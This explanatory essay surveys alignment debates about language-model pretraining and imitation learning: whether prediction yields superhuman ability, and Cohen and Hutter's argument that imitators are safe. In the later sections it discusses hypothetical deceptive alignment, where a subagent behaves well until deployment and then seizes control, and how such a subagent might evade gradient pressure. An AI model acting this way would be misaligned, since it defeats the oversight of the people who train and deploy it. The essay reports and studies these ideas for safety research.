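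A brain's tasks include predicting its next sensory input. To do this perfectly, it would have to understand everything in the observable universe that can be understood. A friend of Kulveit's had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson, which required a mental model of vast numbers of particle collisions and of the machines that recorded them. Astral Codex Ten describes the neuroscience theory behind this, predictive coding, in which the brain learns by adjusting itself after wrong predictions. Knowing that tigers pounce helps someone who meets one predict the next sight and sound. Scott Alexander considers this kind of prediction very close to next-token prediction, though not identical.

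If both tasks are unlimited, their difficulty can't explain why a model would surpass a person. Humans have always predicted their surroundings without becoming superhuman. Kulveit attributes the differences between people and GPTs to the data they predict, their design and their available resources. He calls this a problem of cognitive economy, since a system with limited computation has to use it where it reduces errors most.

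A model that rationed its capacity this way would probably never learn to predict "mongo". Once it recognised a list of random words, it could give many possible words a small probability and use the rest of its capacity on text it could learn more from. Kulveit similarly argues that the easiest way to predict a systematic error, like the pupil's, is often to go through the same faulty process. Trying to predict a random slip would usually be wasted effort, like trying to predict lottery numbers.

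He also denied that a difficult goal makes whoever pursues it more capable. He offered readers a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, and asked whether the offer had made them smarter. One reader answered that it hadn't, but that he had predicted his own sensory input quite well for those five minutes because he was sitting in a quiet room. The reader thought the comparison between brains and GPTs did not hold for the tasks that each has to perform.

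Another reader argued that the training differs, because software modifies a GPT after a wrong prediction, whereas nobody operates on a person's brain after a wrong guess. Kulveit replied that the brain also modifies itself after wrong predictions. He was worried about size instead, since human brains don't multiply in size every few months.

That reply accepts much of Yudkowsky's concern but gives a different reason for it. A prediction task without a ceiling has little effect on a learner whose size and learning speed are fixed. It matters more when developers keep building larger models, because each new model can use its extra capacity to reduce the loss further. How capable they become depends on how efficiently larger models turn data and computation into ability, which can't be inferred from the difficulty of the task alone.

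### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed with Yudkowsky that a GPT could become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he doubted that the difficulty of a task is informative about systems that are far from mastering it. As an example, he invented a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player first sees the opponent's move encrypted with RSA, a widely used method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

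A player who could break the encryption would win every round. In this sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random wins a third of the time. If a trained network also won a third of its games, the extraordinary difficulty of its training task would not be evidence of its intelligence.

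Yudkowsky's hash example has the same problem. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, and it works best when a slightly better method gives a slightly lower loss. A model that has partly worked out how to reverse a strong hash function will usually predict the hidden text no better than before, so training won't reinforce its partial progress. The loss on medical reports can fall gradually, as a model learns which symptoms go together, then how common each disease is, then how specific drugs affect different patients. The hash example therefore proves that the training task isn't limited to human ability, but medical reports are a better guide to what training might produce.

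Christiano also guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on text was much easier than matching humans at what they do. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* supports his distinction between predicting text and other kinds of ability. It compared people with models on text from the web, measuring how often each one's top guess was correct and their perplexity, which is based on the probabilities they gave to the words that came next. People did consistently worse than relatively small language models on both measures. At the time, researchers generally regarded even the leading models as worse than people at answering questions and writing code. Models had therefore surpassed people at next-token prediction without surpassing them at most of the things people use language for.

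### What Yudkowsky was claiming

The experiment supports one part of Yudkowsky's position. In a reply to Kulveit, he said he meant that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task", and that he was not comparing text prediction with every task a human brain might be trying to perform. He wrote his essay in response to people who thought a model trained to imitate human text could have no use for abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that those people were wrong but still thought parts of the essay didn't justify its conclusion.

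A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that Yudkowsky had made a bold claim and then defended a weaker one. The reviewer argued that more intelligent people are better at achieving their goals, so "the task of being a human" doesn't stop at human intelligence either, and thought that Nardo had made the defensible argument more clearly. Someone else read the disputed sentence more modestly, as saying that text prediction, like chess or calculating the digits of pi, leaves room to do better than humans do. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

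On that reading the claim is correct, but it applies to almost every task. A system trained to calculate pi could also keep improving without limit, but only at calculating pi. Text prediction is more important because text covers medicine, law, engineering and human behaviour, and a model can lower its loss by getting better at any of these subjects. Kulveit called GPT-4 superhuman in breadth because no single person could model the writing of all humanity. He thought humanity as a whole might still do better if each person studied one other person in depth and predicted only that person's words.

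The argument therefore refutes the claim that pretraining stops rewarding new ability once a model reaches the level of the people who wrote its text, but it leaves open whether any particular model will get that far. On the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know whether language models will learn enough to automate scientific and technological progress. They also describe AlphaGo Zero, which overtook the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without human games to learn from. This shows that machine learning in general isn't limited to human ability, but AlphaGo Zero was trained to win, so it is weak evidence about what prediction can achieve.

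The argument is also compatible with Steven Byrnes's doubt that networks can learn from existing text how to keep inventing new fields for centuries. Even if a loss would reward that ability, a network might not acquire it, just as a network might not learn to factor 200-digit numbers when its loss rewards factoring.

### Whether predictors think like people

Yudkowsky also thought it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do, since predicting text is both harder than being a human and different from it. He compared this to making a handaxe, where the toolmaker predicts how a piece of flint will chip without behaving like a flint.

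The comparison works less well for predicting people, because writers, unlike flints, reason. If a text contains the question 17 × 24, the obvious way to predict the answer, 408, is to multiply, and the training data contains many worked examples. Kulveit thought that limited resources could push a model towards human methods where those take the fewest resources, and towards very different methods elsewhere. He expected a mixture at the level of GPT-4. Christiano also thought it an open question whether models do their most useful thinking in order to predict people or by predicting them. Yudkowsky's reviewer added that the extra difficulty was irrelevant, because a task can require unfamiliar ways of thinking simply by being different.

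Strange internal mechanisms don't settle the question. The rotating curves that Anthropic found in Claude as it predicted line breaks look nothing like a person's experience of reaching the end of a line. But people can't observe how their own neurons work, and in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites research suggesting that the brain cells that track location use high-dimensional doughnut shapes.

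## The view that a good imitator of humans is about as safe as a human

A model could compute in ways that no brain does and still act as a person would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. They base their argument on the system's outward behaviour.

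In the scenario they consider, a system gains total control over humanity and then kills everyone or lets everyone die. No human has ever gained that much control, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. An advanced imitator should not behave this way, because training pushes it towards behaviour that nobody could distinguish from a person's.

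Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects imitation to end in catastrophe has to explain carefully how training would fail to produce an accurate imitator. They reply to six such explanations, most of which involve a goal-directed process arising inside the imitator and taking over its behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter's claim is only about extinction, so it allows that an imitator might commit fraud or spread propaganda. It also assumes that the imitator is advanced, since a weak one might do things no human would. They worry about other kinds of AI, especially reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict such planners without placing the same burden on imitators.

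The argument applies most directly to a base model trained on human writing, and less directly to the models that companies deploy in 2026, which are not pure imitators.

### Ability and motive

When Grilo (2024) shared a draft of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett commented that he agreed with its conclusion but found the reasoning weak. He argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. Nobody has seen what a person would do with that much power, so history is little evidence that an imitator with the same power would hold back.

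Vasco Grilo replied that most people wouldn't seek such power. He said that someone who received 10 million dollars, for example, would have little reason to take risks to turn it into 10 trillion. Barnett thought many people would want the 10 trillion if they could get it, and said he would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent did. Both were fairly confident that hardly anyone would want humanity to die out.

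Barnett's objection doesn't refute the original argument, because an accurate imitator would reproduce people's limitations along with their choices. If no human can plan a successful takeover, an accurate imitator wouldn't write a successful plan either. But the objection does change the reason for thinking imitators are safe. Barnett expects them to be safe because he doubts they will become enormously powerful, and he doesn't think weakness is a sound guarantee of safety in the long run.

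Steven Byrnes's argument relies more on motives. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that imitators are not ruthless by default because the humans they imitate are not. By "ruthless" he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever it pays, without caring who lives or dies. He expects this of systems that search for the actions that best achieve an objective. If designers penalise lying, for instance, such a system may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter about imitators, although he is far more pessimistic than most researchers about AI in general.

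### A learner that asks for help

Both versions of the argument depend on the imitation staying accurate once the system starts acting, when one mistake can lead it into situations its demonstrator never faced. Most earlier theory avoided this problem by studying tasks that restart, so that mistakes have no lasting effects. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a learner for a world that never restarts. The learner keeps learning while it acts and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator.

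The learner begins with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis has a starting weight and gives a probability for every action in every situation. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This shifts weight toward hypotheses that predict the demonstrator well.

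To choose an action, the learner ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction, α, of the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. If the kept hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the learner asks the demonstrator to decide.

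Suppose the learner is imitating the speaker who says "yes" to 70 per cent of invitations, and it has kept two hypotheses, one that she says "yes" 70 per cent of the time and another that she says it 60 per cent of the time. The learner says "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent, and it asks her the remaining 10 per cent of the time. She answers "no" to 30 per cent of those questions, so the total probability of "no" is 33 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if she had made every decision herself.

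As long as the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the learner never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. Asking her can raise an action's total probability above hers, but by a factor of at most one plus the probability of asking, which is 1.1 in this example. An action she would never take still has a probability of zero. These small increases multiply over many decisions, so the learner stays close to her behaviour only if its questions become rare.

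Cohen and colleagues proved that they do. If the correct hypothesis has starting weight *w*, the probability that it always stays among those kept is at least 1 − α/*w*. The learner's probabilities of asking, each cubed and added up over all time, have an expected total of at most:

(number of possible actions) × (24/*w* + 12) ÷ α³

Because this total is finite, the questions become less frequent, though they may never stop. The final theorem applies to any event that would be very unlikely if the demonstrator made every decision. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the event happens with the imitator in charge and that the correct hypothesis is still among those kept. The limit approaches zero as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. The theorem doesn't require a list of dangerous events in advance, but it assumes that the world responds to an action in the same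 way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

As a test, the researchers simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each recommendation she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the imitator considers 531,441 hypotheses about how often she says "yes" to each. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator consulted the agent an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three-eighths of the steps, so the agent handled about 4 per cent of the requests.

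The theorems guarantee much less than the simulation achieved. With equal starting weights, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ on the total in this example, although a run of 32,768 steps could never produce a total above 32,768. The simulation is therefore evidence that the method works on a simple problem, while the formula proves only that the questions eventually become rare.

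The theorems also require the correct hypothesis to be on the learner's list. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ from the real person. Someone has to set α well below the correct hypothesis's starting weight, but nobody knows that weight, and a smaller α makes the learner ask more questions.

Paul Christiano raised a concern about the number of queries in the comments on Cohen's post about the theorem, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He imagined many false hypotheses that match the person perfectly until a decision where a mistake would be catastrophic. If the learner can't identify that decision, it may have to query the person about every one. The number of queries could then grow in proportion to 1/*w*, and he thought *w* might be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a realistic model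 of a person.

Cohen considered that case far-fetched. He expected each early observation to rule out at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the correct one, so a modest number would remove most of them. After that, the number of questions needed would depend on how much more weight the dangerous hypotheses had than the correct one. Christiano thought this ratio might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would still require an impossible number of questions.

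Training an ordinary language model produces one network, whereas this learner keeps a ranked list of hypotheses. A base model also has no built-in way to hand a decision to the person it imitates. One commenter thought most of the danger came from the differences between real training and this ideal. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible under its assumptions, but it does not guarantee that existing models are safe.

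### Imitators with less skill than the person

Christiano had doubted the safety of simple imitation in an earlier series of posts on Arbital. *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This design is appealing because the copycat should never do anything the user wouldn't do, so it wouldn't make an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would. Christiano thought this no longer held when a machine couldn't match the user's abilities.

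He gives the example of a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Because the person never stacks that slowly, the robot's best imitation, by several natural measures, is to knock the blocks over every time. A perfect copy of the person would usually succeed, and a robot rewarded for stacking blocks would learn to do it slowly.

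The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's is one measure that leads to this result. It is 4.3 bits if the robot always fails, but infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never stacks slowly.

Next-token prediction uses the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over what people did instead of what the imitator does. It heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to something people often write, but barely penalises it for sometimes doing things no person would do. Assigning 1 per cent of probability to such behaviour increases the loss by only about 0.015 bits per decision. Cohen and colleagues' theorem limits the divergence in the direction that heavily penalises such behaviour. That direction is better for safety, but it also makes the robot knock over the blocks.

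In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes solving this by having the person do the task in a way the machine can copy. In the block example, the person would stack the blocks slowly. A second AI system is trained to tell the two apart, the machine is trained to pass as the person, and the person tries to pass as the machine while still completing the task. Nobody rewards the machine for results in the world, so only the person plans towards an outcome.

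This limits the machine to what Christiano calls the "intersection" of its abilities and the person's, which can be smaller than either. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, they have no way of moving in common, although both can move. The remedy therefore ensures that the behaviour still comes from humans, but it rules out some tasks that the machine could have done in its own way.

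### Fiction, cruelty and deceit

Language models learn from novels and propaganda as well as from the writing of careful, well-meaning people. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own actions as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. The model predicts that the AI in such a story would take over the world, and acts accordingly.

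They reply that the model would have little reason to think it was in such a story unless someone deliberately began one. Even then, it would be imitating a human author who doesn't know how to take over the world. If a novelist wrote about a conquering superintelligence in a document connected to the internet, the character's actions would not conquer anything, and neither would those written by an accurate imitation of the novelist.

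This reply works well for extinction but is less reassuring about crimes that writers understand. A novelist can write a convincing blackmail letter, and so could a model imitating one. If the model's output goes to a mail server, someone may receive that letter. The reply also depends on the model using only what the author knows. A model that knows more than the author could use that knowledge to make the plan work, though it would then imitate the author less accurately.

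Real people can also have terrible aims. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Geoffrey Miller called the argument naive because some religious extremists, racists and radical environmentalists want mass death, and an AI could imitate them. Grilo answered that terrorist groups will not be able to afford the most powerful models. He considered extinction very unlikely as long as those models imitate most of humanity. He also thought that few people who call for a smaller population would kill to achieve it.

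Rare malice still matters when a system makes many decisions. If one writer in 10,000 would sabotage a task when given the chance, a model that imitated writers in their true proportions would sabotage about 100 tasks in a million. Cohen and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it compares the imitator with its demonstrators and does not show that they are good.

### One person and many copies

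A company can run thousands of copies of an imitator, each working faster than a person. If 10,000 copies worked at 100 times human speed, they would do a million years of human work each year. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control, but individual humans sleep, age and need other people's cooperation. Their observation is therefore weaker evidence about what many coordinated copies could do, even if each copy behaves exactly as one person would.

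Imitation is also harder to define at that scale. Christiano explains what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation" by imagining the person operating the machine by remote control. Nobody could operate 10,000 machines at 100 times normal speed, so the copies would have no demonstration to follow. They would have to extrapolate from the behaviour of people who never had so much power.

Grilo expected that having many imitators would make the world safer, because any one of them would have to overcome all the others. This is reasonable if they imitate different people and work for different owners. But copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, and a situation that led one copy to act badly would probably lead the others to do the same.

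If a copy of the travel agent worked 100 times as fast as she does and still referred 4 per cent of its decisions to her, it would send her four times as many as she could handle. Christiano also wondered whether many systems designed to wait when uncertain might all stop at once, which could itself be dangerous.

Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by making a very faithful copy of one trustworthy person. Cole Wyeth proposes such a plan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He thinks the biggest difficulty is ensuring that the model never has to predict the world beyond that person. For example, if her next message depends on tomorrow's news, a model can imitate her better by predicting the news, and its abilities are then no longer limited to hers.

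### Usefulness beyond imitation

An exact imitator can be valuable without exceeding human ability. A model that imitates a travel agent saves her most of her working time, although her clients get no better recommendations. But a company that wants a cure no scientist has found needs the system to do something that none of the people it imitates have done, and the system's similarity to them then becomes weaker evidence that it is safe.

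Byrnes doubts that imitation can lead to superintelligence, and he expects developers to give up the safety of imitation in one of two ways. They may leave language models as imitators and eventually build something else that is superintelligent, or they may add a powerful search for actions that achieve goals to the language models. He expects either system to be ruthless by default. One commenter replied that humans also pursue goals, but with social instincts that restrain them, and that an imitator might learn both together. The commenter still expected developers to produce ruthless systems by accident unless they were very careful or very lucky.

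Christiano hoped to make systems more capable while still training them by imitation. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he accepts that a system trained to imitate an expert directly will not outperform the expert and will copy the expert's quirks. However, the expert can use AI assistants, and a new system can learn to imitate the expert and the assistants working together. He thought such teams could far exceed human ability. Because the new system would be imitating machines as well as a person, it would be only as safe as the assistants and the person's supervision of them.

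Another method is to generate many outputs from an imitator and select the best. Suppose a mathematician would find a certain proof once in a million attempts. A program that generated a million attempts from the imitator and ran each through a proof checker would find a valid proof about 63 per cent of the time. Choosing one output from a million can make any particular output up to a million times as likely. If the mathematician would produce a certain harmful output once in a billion attempts, selection could raise its probability to as much as one in a thousand.

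The method of selection determines how close the risk comes to that limit. A proof checker accepts or rejects an attempt based on its logic, so it favours harmful outputs only when they happen to accompany valid proofs. A program that selected business plans by expected profit might favour fraud. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from human behaviour than a single selection can, because each round of training builds on the behaviour the last round strengthened. Developers often add a penalty to keep the model close to the original imitator, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can become unreliable.

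## The view that a predictor can pursue ends of its own, and the replies

Rewards can make a system behave less like humans, and some researchers think prediction alone could do so too. A network that predicts people very well might contain a subagent, a goal-directed process with aims that nobody in the training data had. Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer depend on such a subagent.

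Some of the people who raise the possibility that a predictor could pursue its own ends are tentative about it. Paul Christiano thinks his own argument may be correct for the systems people end up building, and Gwern Branwen considers his own scenario only plausible enough to discuss. Both sides generally accept that predicting people well requires some ability to plan, but they disagree about what the planning would be for and whether it would extend beyond the prediction itself.

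### A process that directs attention

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an "oracle", a proposed superintelligent AI that would only answer questions, would need goals to decide what information to gather and which methods to try as it thought. He was replying to proponents of oracles, who often thought that such a system would need no goals.

Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitation. To predict a person very accurately, a system has to decide where to direct its limited attention. If the next words are the factors of a large number, for instance, it has to choose which divisors to try. These choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, and a capable subagent would notice this and try to take control.

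Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) accept the start of this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a study of how to use powerful predictors safely. They think any competent predictor probably has to manage its own time and attention, because it can't model the whole world in equal detail. They also worry that a predictor might come to treat the rest of the world as another resource for its calculations, and rearrange it to predict better.

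Cohen and Hutter reject the claim that seeking accuracy leads to seeking control. They point out that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, while the idea that most goals call for seizing power is most plausible for long-term ones. In their main reply, they compare two models the subagent could have of the effects of its own actions.

In the narrower model, Model N, the subagent's choices affect only the calculation in progress. Trying the right divisors first improves the prediction, and nothing after the calculation ends matters. In the wider model, Model M, the same choice changes the state of a computer on Earth, which could affect the people and machines around it.

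Both models fit everything the subagent has experienced. Engineers build computers so that a calculation doesn't disturb the outside world before it produces its output. A hardware flaw might still let a calculation do this, but it rarely happens by accident, and a subagent that used Model N would have no reason to try it for the first time. Cohen and Hutter think a subagent would use Model N because it is simpler and works equally well.

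One objection is that Model M might require nothing extra, because the subagent has to understand Earth anyway to predict people, and Earth includes the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that a description of Earth covers only what actually happens there, including the action the subagent takes. To choose, the subagent has to compare several actions, most of which it will never take. Model M therefore needs an additional rule for changing the state of one computer and working out how the rest of the world would respond. In Model N, the choice is a variable in a small calculation, and the subagent can set it to any value.

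Pretraining gives some support to this reply. The training text is fixed, so a model's predictions can't change later text to make it easier to predict, and training never rewards an attempt to do so.

A defender of Yudkowsky's argument can answer that capable reasoners often foresee effects they have never observed. Physicists worked out that a nuclear chain reaction was possible before anyone had produced one. A subagent that had learned from human text how computers work might similarly work out that its choices have physical effects. Cohen and Hutter would reply that such reasoning wastes computation because it can't improve the prediction, so training would not favor it.

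The disagreement therefore depends on whether a process that training shaped for a narrow purpose keeps to that purpose. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim to know, and they think it would be very hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a predictor treats the outside world as part of its own machinery. They hope that the right boundary between predictor and world is the more natural one to learn, or that researchers will be able to check it by examining the network's internal workings.

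They also describe a danger that doesn't require the predictor to want power. A predictor might search for a program that solves a difficult part of its task, and run one that turns out to have harmful aims. Unlike an agent that shared human values, a pure predictor would have no reason to avoid this.

### Planning learned from people

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics, or planning how to reach a goal, must itself contain the ability to do those things. Cohen and Hutter consider the further claim that the planning routine inside such a system would discover that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends.

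One reply is that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do. Suppose a model is predicting a manager who wants a factory to make computers, and who can send emails and use a bank account. The routine may work out which emails would get the computers made, but nothing happens unless someone sends them. Inside the model, the plan is only a step towards predicting what the manager will write. To carry out a plan directly, the routine would need actions that change the memory of the computer it runs on, and predicting the manager doesn't require such actions.

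Cohen and Hutter also distinguish ordinary human planning, which is often good but a bit lazy, from planning that uses every resource within reach. Only ordinary planning helps predict people.

This is a good reply to the argument as stated. If a company connects the model to a mail server, a plan can take effect, but it is still the plan the manager would have made.

The reply is less reassuring about later training. Hubinger and colleagues think that such training might repurpose the planning machinery a model uses to predict people. In their example, developers reward a model for being helpful, and at first it predicts what a very helpful assistant would do. Training might then discard most of the model's representation of that assistant and keep only the planning part, which would choose the model's actions directly. Cohen and Hutter's paper doesn't cover this case because it is about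 pure imitators.

### Planning without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2019) suggested that a network imitating people might learn their planning slightly wrongly. People plan over a limited period, and many of their goals can be fully satisfied. The network might learn to plan without these limits, and could then pursue a goal much further than the person it was imitating.

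In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, "do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". A learner biased towards simple explanations might therefore predict that people will act optimally, which usually involves taking control of all available resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody has ever behaved that way. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but won't take over the world to perfect it. A model that always predicted optimal behaviour would therefore be inaccurate about people. A model that predicted it only in a few situations, and human behaviour everywhere else, would be more complicated than one that always predicted human behaviour.

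Training can correct Krueger's mistake only if the mistake raises the loss on the training data. Suppose the human limits affect one decision in a thousand. On those decisions, an accurate model gives the person's choice a probability of 90 per cent, and a model without the limits gives it 1 per cent. The second model's loss is higher by about 6.5 bits on each of those decisions, or 0.0065 bits on average across all decisions. Over a billion decisions, this adds up to 6.5 million bits, which is a clear training signal for correcting the mistake. But if the limits never affect a decision in the training data, the two models have the same loss.

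Human writing is full of people who settle for a good enough result or stop work for dinner, so Cohen and Hutter's reply is convincing for familiar situations. Krueger's concern is harder to dismiss for situations unlike those in the data, such as one where the imitator has enormous power. He was unsure how much the problem mattered. He thought that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless, and that developers might be able to choose networks that can't learn this kind of planning.

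### A subagent that waits for deployment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that training selects a model by its outputs, not its goals. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn the lamp on. If the reward depends only on whether the lamp is on, a system whose goal is to press the button and one whose goal is light will behave identically. Training can't distinguish them by their behavior, although they would behave differently if someone disconnected the button.

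The same problem makes deceptive alignment possible, where a model behaves well during training only because this helps it achieve a different goal later. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitators, a subagent understands that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training will change its weights if it predicts poorly, and that its outputs will affect the world once people use the model. It therefore imitates humans accurately until deployment and then tries to take control.

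Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning, and that the paper argues only that deceptive alignment could happen. They are right that the examples are weak evidence about imitators, but the point about outputs and goals applies to any training that measures only outputs, including next-token prediction.

They also doubt that the subagent would come to believe these things. Its existence depends on helping the network make accurate predictions, and to do that it can treat the network as a short calculation that receives information about a larger world and then ends. It need not expect anything to exist after the next change to the weights, or regard the changed network as itself. They think these beliefs are additional assumptions in the argument, not obvious facts that any intelligent process would discover.

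In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues also consider deception less likely in a predictor than in a model trained to satisfy human preferences, because predicting the next token is a very simple goal to add once a model understands the world, while human preferences are complicated. Training a predictor is therefore less likely to produce a model with some simpler goal and a plan to hide it. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward a model for caring about the future, and a model gains little at first from understanding its own situation.

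They still see ways it could happen. A sincere predictor has to learn exactly what it is predicting, including how people turned events in the world into training text. If that is complicated, a deceptive goal might be simpler, so they suggest collecting data as simply as possible. They also expect a model's understanding of its own situation to become useful eventually, because it could help the model predict how people chose the training data or what AI companies will do.

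Cohen and Hutter's other objection is that training would gradually remove the subagent even if it had the right beliefs. To predict people well, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would write, which they call the subimitator. During training, the subagent only has to ensure that the subimitator runs and its answer becomes the network's output. They compare the subagent to a monarch who has great power but must never use it, a role that requires no ability.

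Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Cohen and Hutter argue that the subagent can't control how training changes all the weights it depends on, because there may be a huge number of them and its only useful choice each time is to approve the subimitator's answer. If it withheld approval, the predictions would get worse, and training would change the weights responsible.

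Those weights could also do something more useful, such as recognising exceptions to the subimitator's usual answers. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a fixed "yes" and reuse its weights. Cohen and Hutter expect similar pressure even if the subagent and subimitator share all their weights. They imagine a network that identifies the subject of an image and the artist of a piece of music. If training continues on images alone, the network will gradually lose its ability to identify artists.

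A defender can answer that the gradient only measures the effects of small changes. If the subagent approves the answer firmly enough, small changes to its weights barely affect the output, so training barely changes them. As a simple illustration, imagine that a score *s* determines what fraction of the subimitator's answer reaches the output:

fraction = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

At a score of 2, the fraction is 88 per cent, and a small increase in the score raises the fraction by about a tenth of that increase. At a score of 10, the fraction is above 99.99 per cent, and the same increase has less than one two-thousandth of that effect. The pressure on the weights that determine the score falls by the same factor. If some weights matter only after the subagent detects that people are using the model, training data that never triggers them puts no direct pressure on them.

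Cohen and Hutter could respond that these weights still have better uses, and that developers often add a penalty that slowly shrinks weights that don't reduce the loss. The defender could answer that training changes the weights in small steps and may never reach the better use. How quickly a subagent would disappear then depends on the design of the network and the length of the training.

Cohen and Hutter accept that this argument isn't conclusive, and they are more confident in arguments that don't depend on a network's design. They are less sure about networks that reuse weights in several places, because the subagent and subimitator could then overlap. Language models reuse the same weights for every token, so this caution may apply to them.

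They have a stronger case about how the subagent would arise. It would have to survive by improving predictions until it understood training well enough to deceive anyone. The most plausible origin is the planning machinery that a model needs to predict people, which could later acquire a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues think this is especially likely during reinforcement learning. For pretraining alone, the disagreement is about whether a subagent can last through long training when a fixed "yes" would contribute just as much.

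### Intelligent beings behind the data

Christiano's 2016 argument is about an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data. It weights these programs by the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument with more explanation and examples.

A short program could describe a universe with simple physical laws in which intelligent life appears. Christiano suggests that its inhabitants might realise that a predictor elsewhere is testing their universe as an explanation for its data. They could then produce data that matches the predictor's data, such as records of human behaviour. Once the predictor relied on the program, they could produce a false continuation at an important moment, perhaps one that led people to build an AI that served the inhabitants'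 interests.

Cohen and Hutter reply that there is a shorter explanation of the same data. The inhabitants would need a way to choose worlds that are important and easy to influence, and Earth would have to be among them. Another program could choose a world the same way and output its data directly, without inhabitants to copy it. The difficulty of specifying where on Earth the data comes from also gives the inhabitants no advantage, because they would have to specify the same location.

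In a debate with Cohen in 2021, Christiano argued that the inhabitants would still have an advantage because they could put their data where a short program was likely to read it, whereas a particular camera or hard drive on Earth is in an arbitrary place. Cohen answered that they would be guessing, since they could never observe which part of their universe the program reads. The argument depends on which explanation is shorter, and both had only rough estimates of the lengths.

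Cole Wyeth was once sceptical for another reason. He thought that if a predictor reasons correctly and concludes that its data may come from a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, and that the predictor isn't really being attacked. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he reports that he has partly changed his mind.

A real predictor also has limited computing power. In a discussion of the post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a defender of Christiano's argument agreed that a hostile hypothesis would have to use a more efficient method than the predictor that contained it. They didn't see this as a serious obstacle, because methods of solving the same problem often vary greatly in efficiency.

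Hubinger and colleagues think the danger depends on how a predictor represents the source of its data. If it has learned to predict whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, there is no reason for it to model a simulated version of those websites. A predictor that searches through every possible source might model one. For a language model, this seems the least pressing of the six arguments, because a network with limited capacity is unlikely to represent an entire alien civilisation if doing so doesn't improve its predictions of human text.

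### Text that a dangerous AI might have written

In Branwen's story, a model acts out the part of a conquering AI. Cohen and Hutter replied that the model would only be imitating a human author who doesn't know how to take over the world.

That reply works only if the model is predicting a human author. Hubinger and colleagues describe how an accurate predictor could instead predict an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI improves, a request for outstanding work in other fields could similarly lead a model to predict what an AI would produce.

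They saw a hint of this in GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. After it wrote an article about the future of AI, they asked it to complete the line naming the author, and it answered "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained that version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

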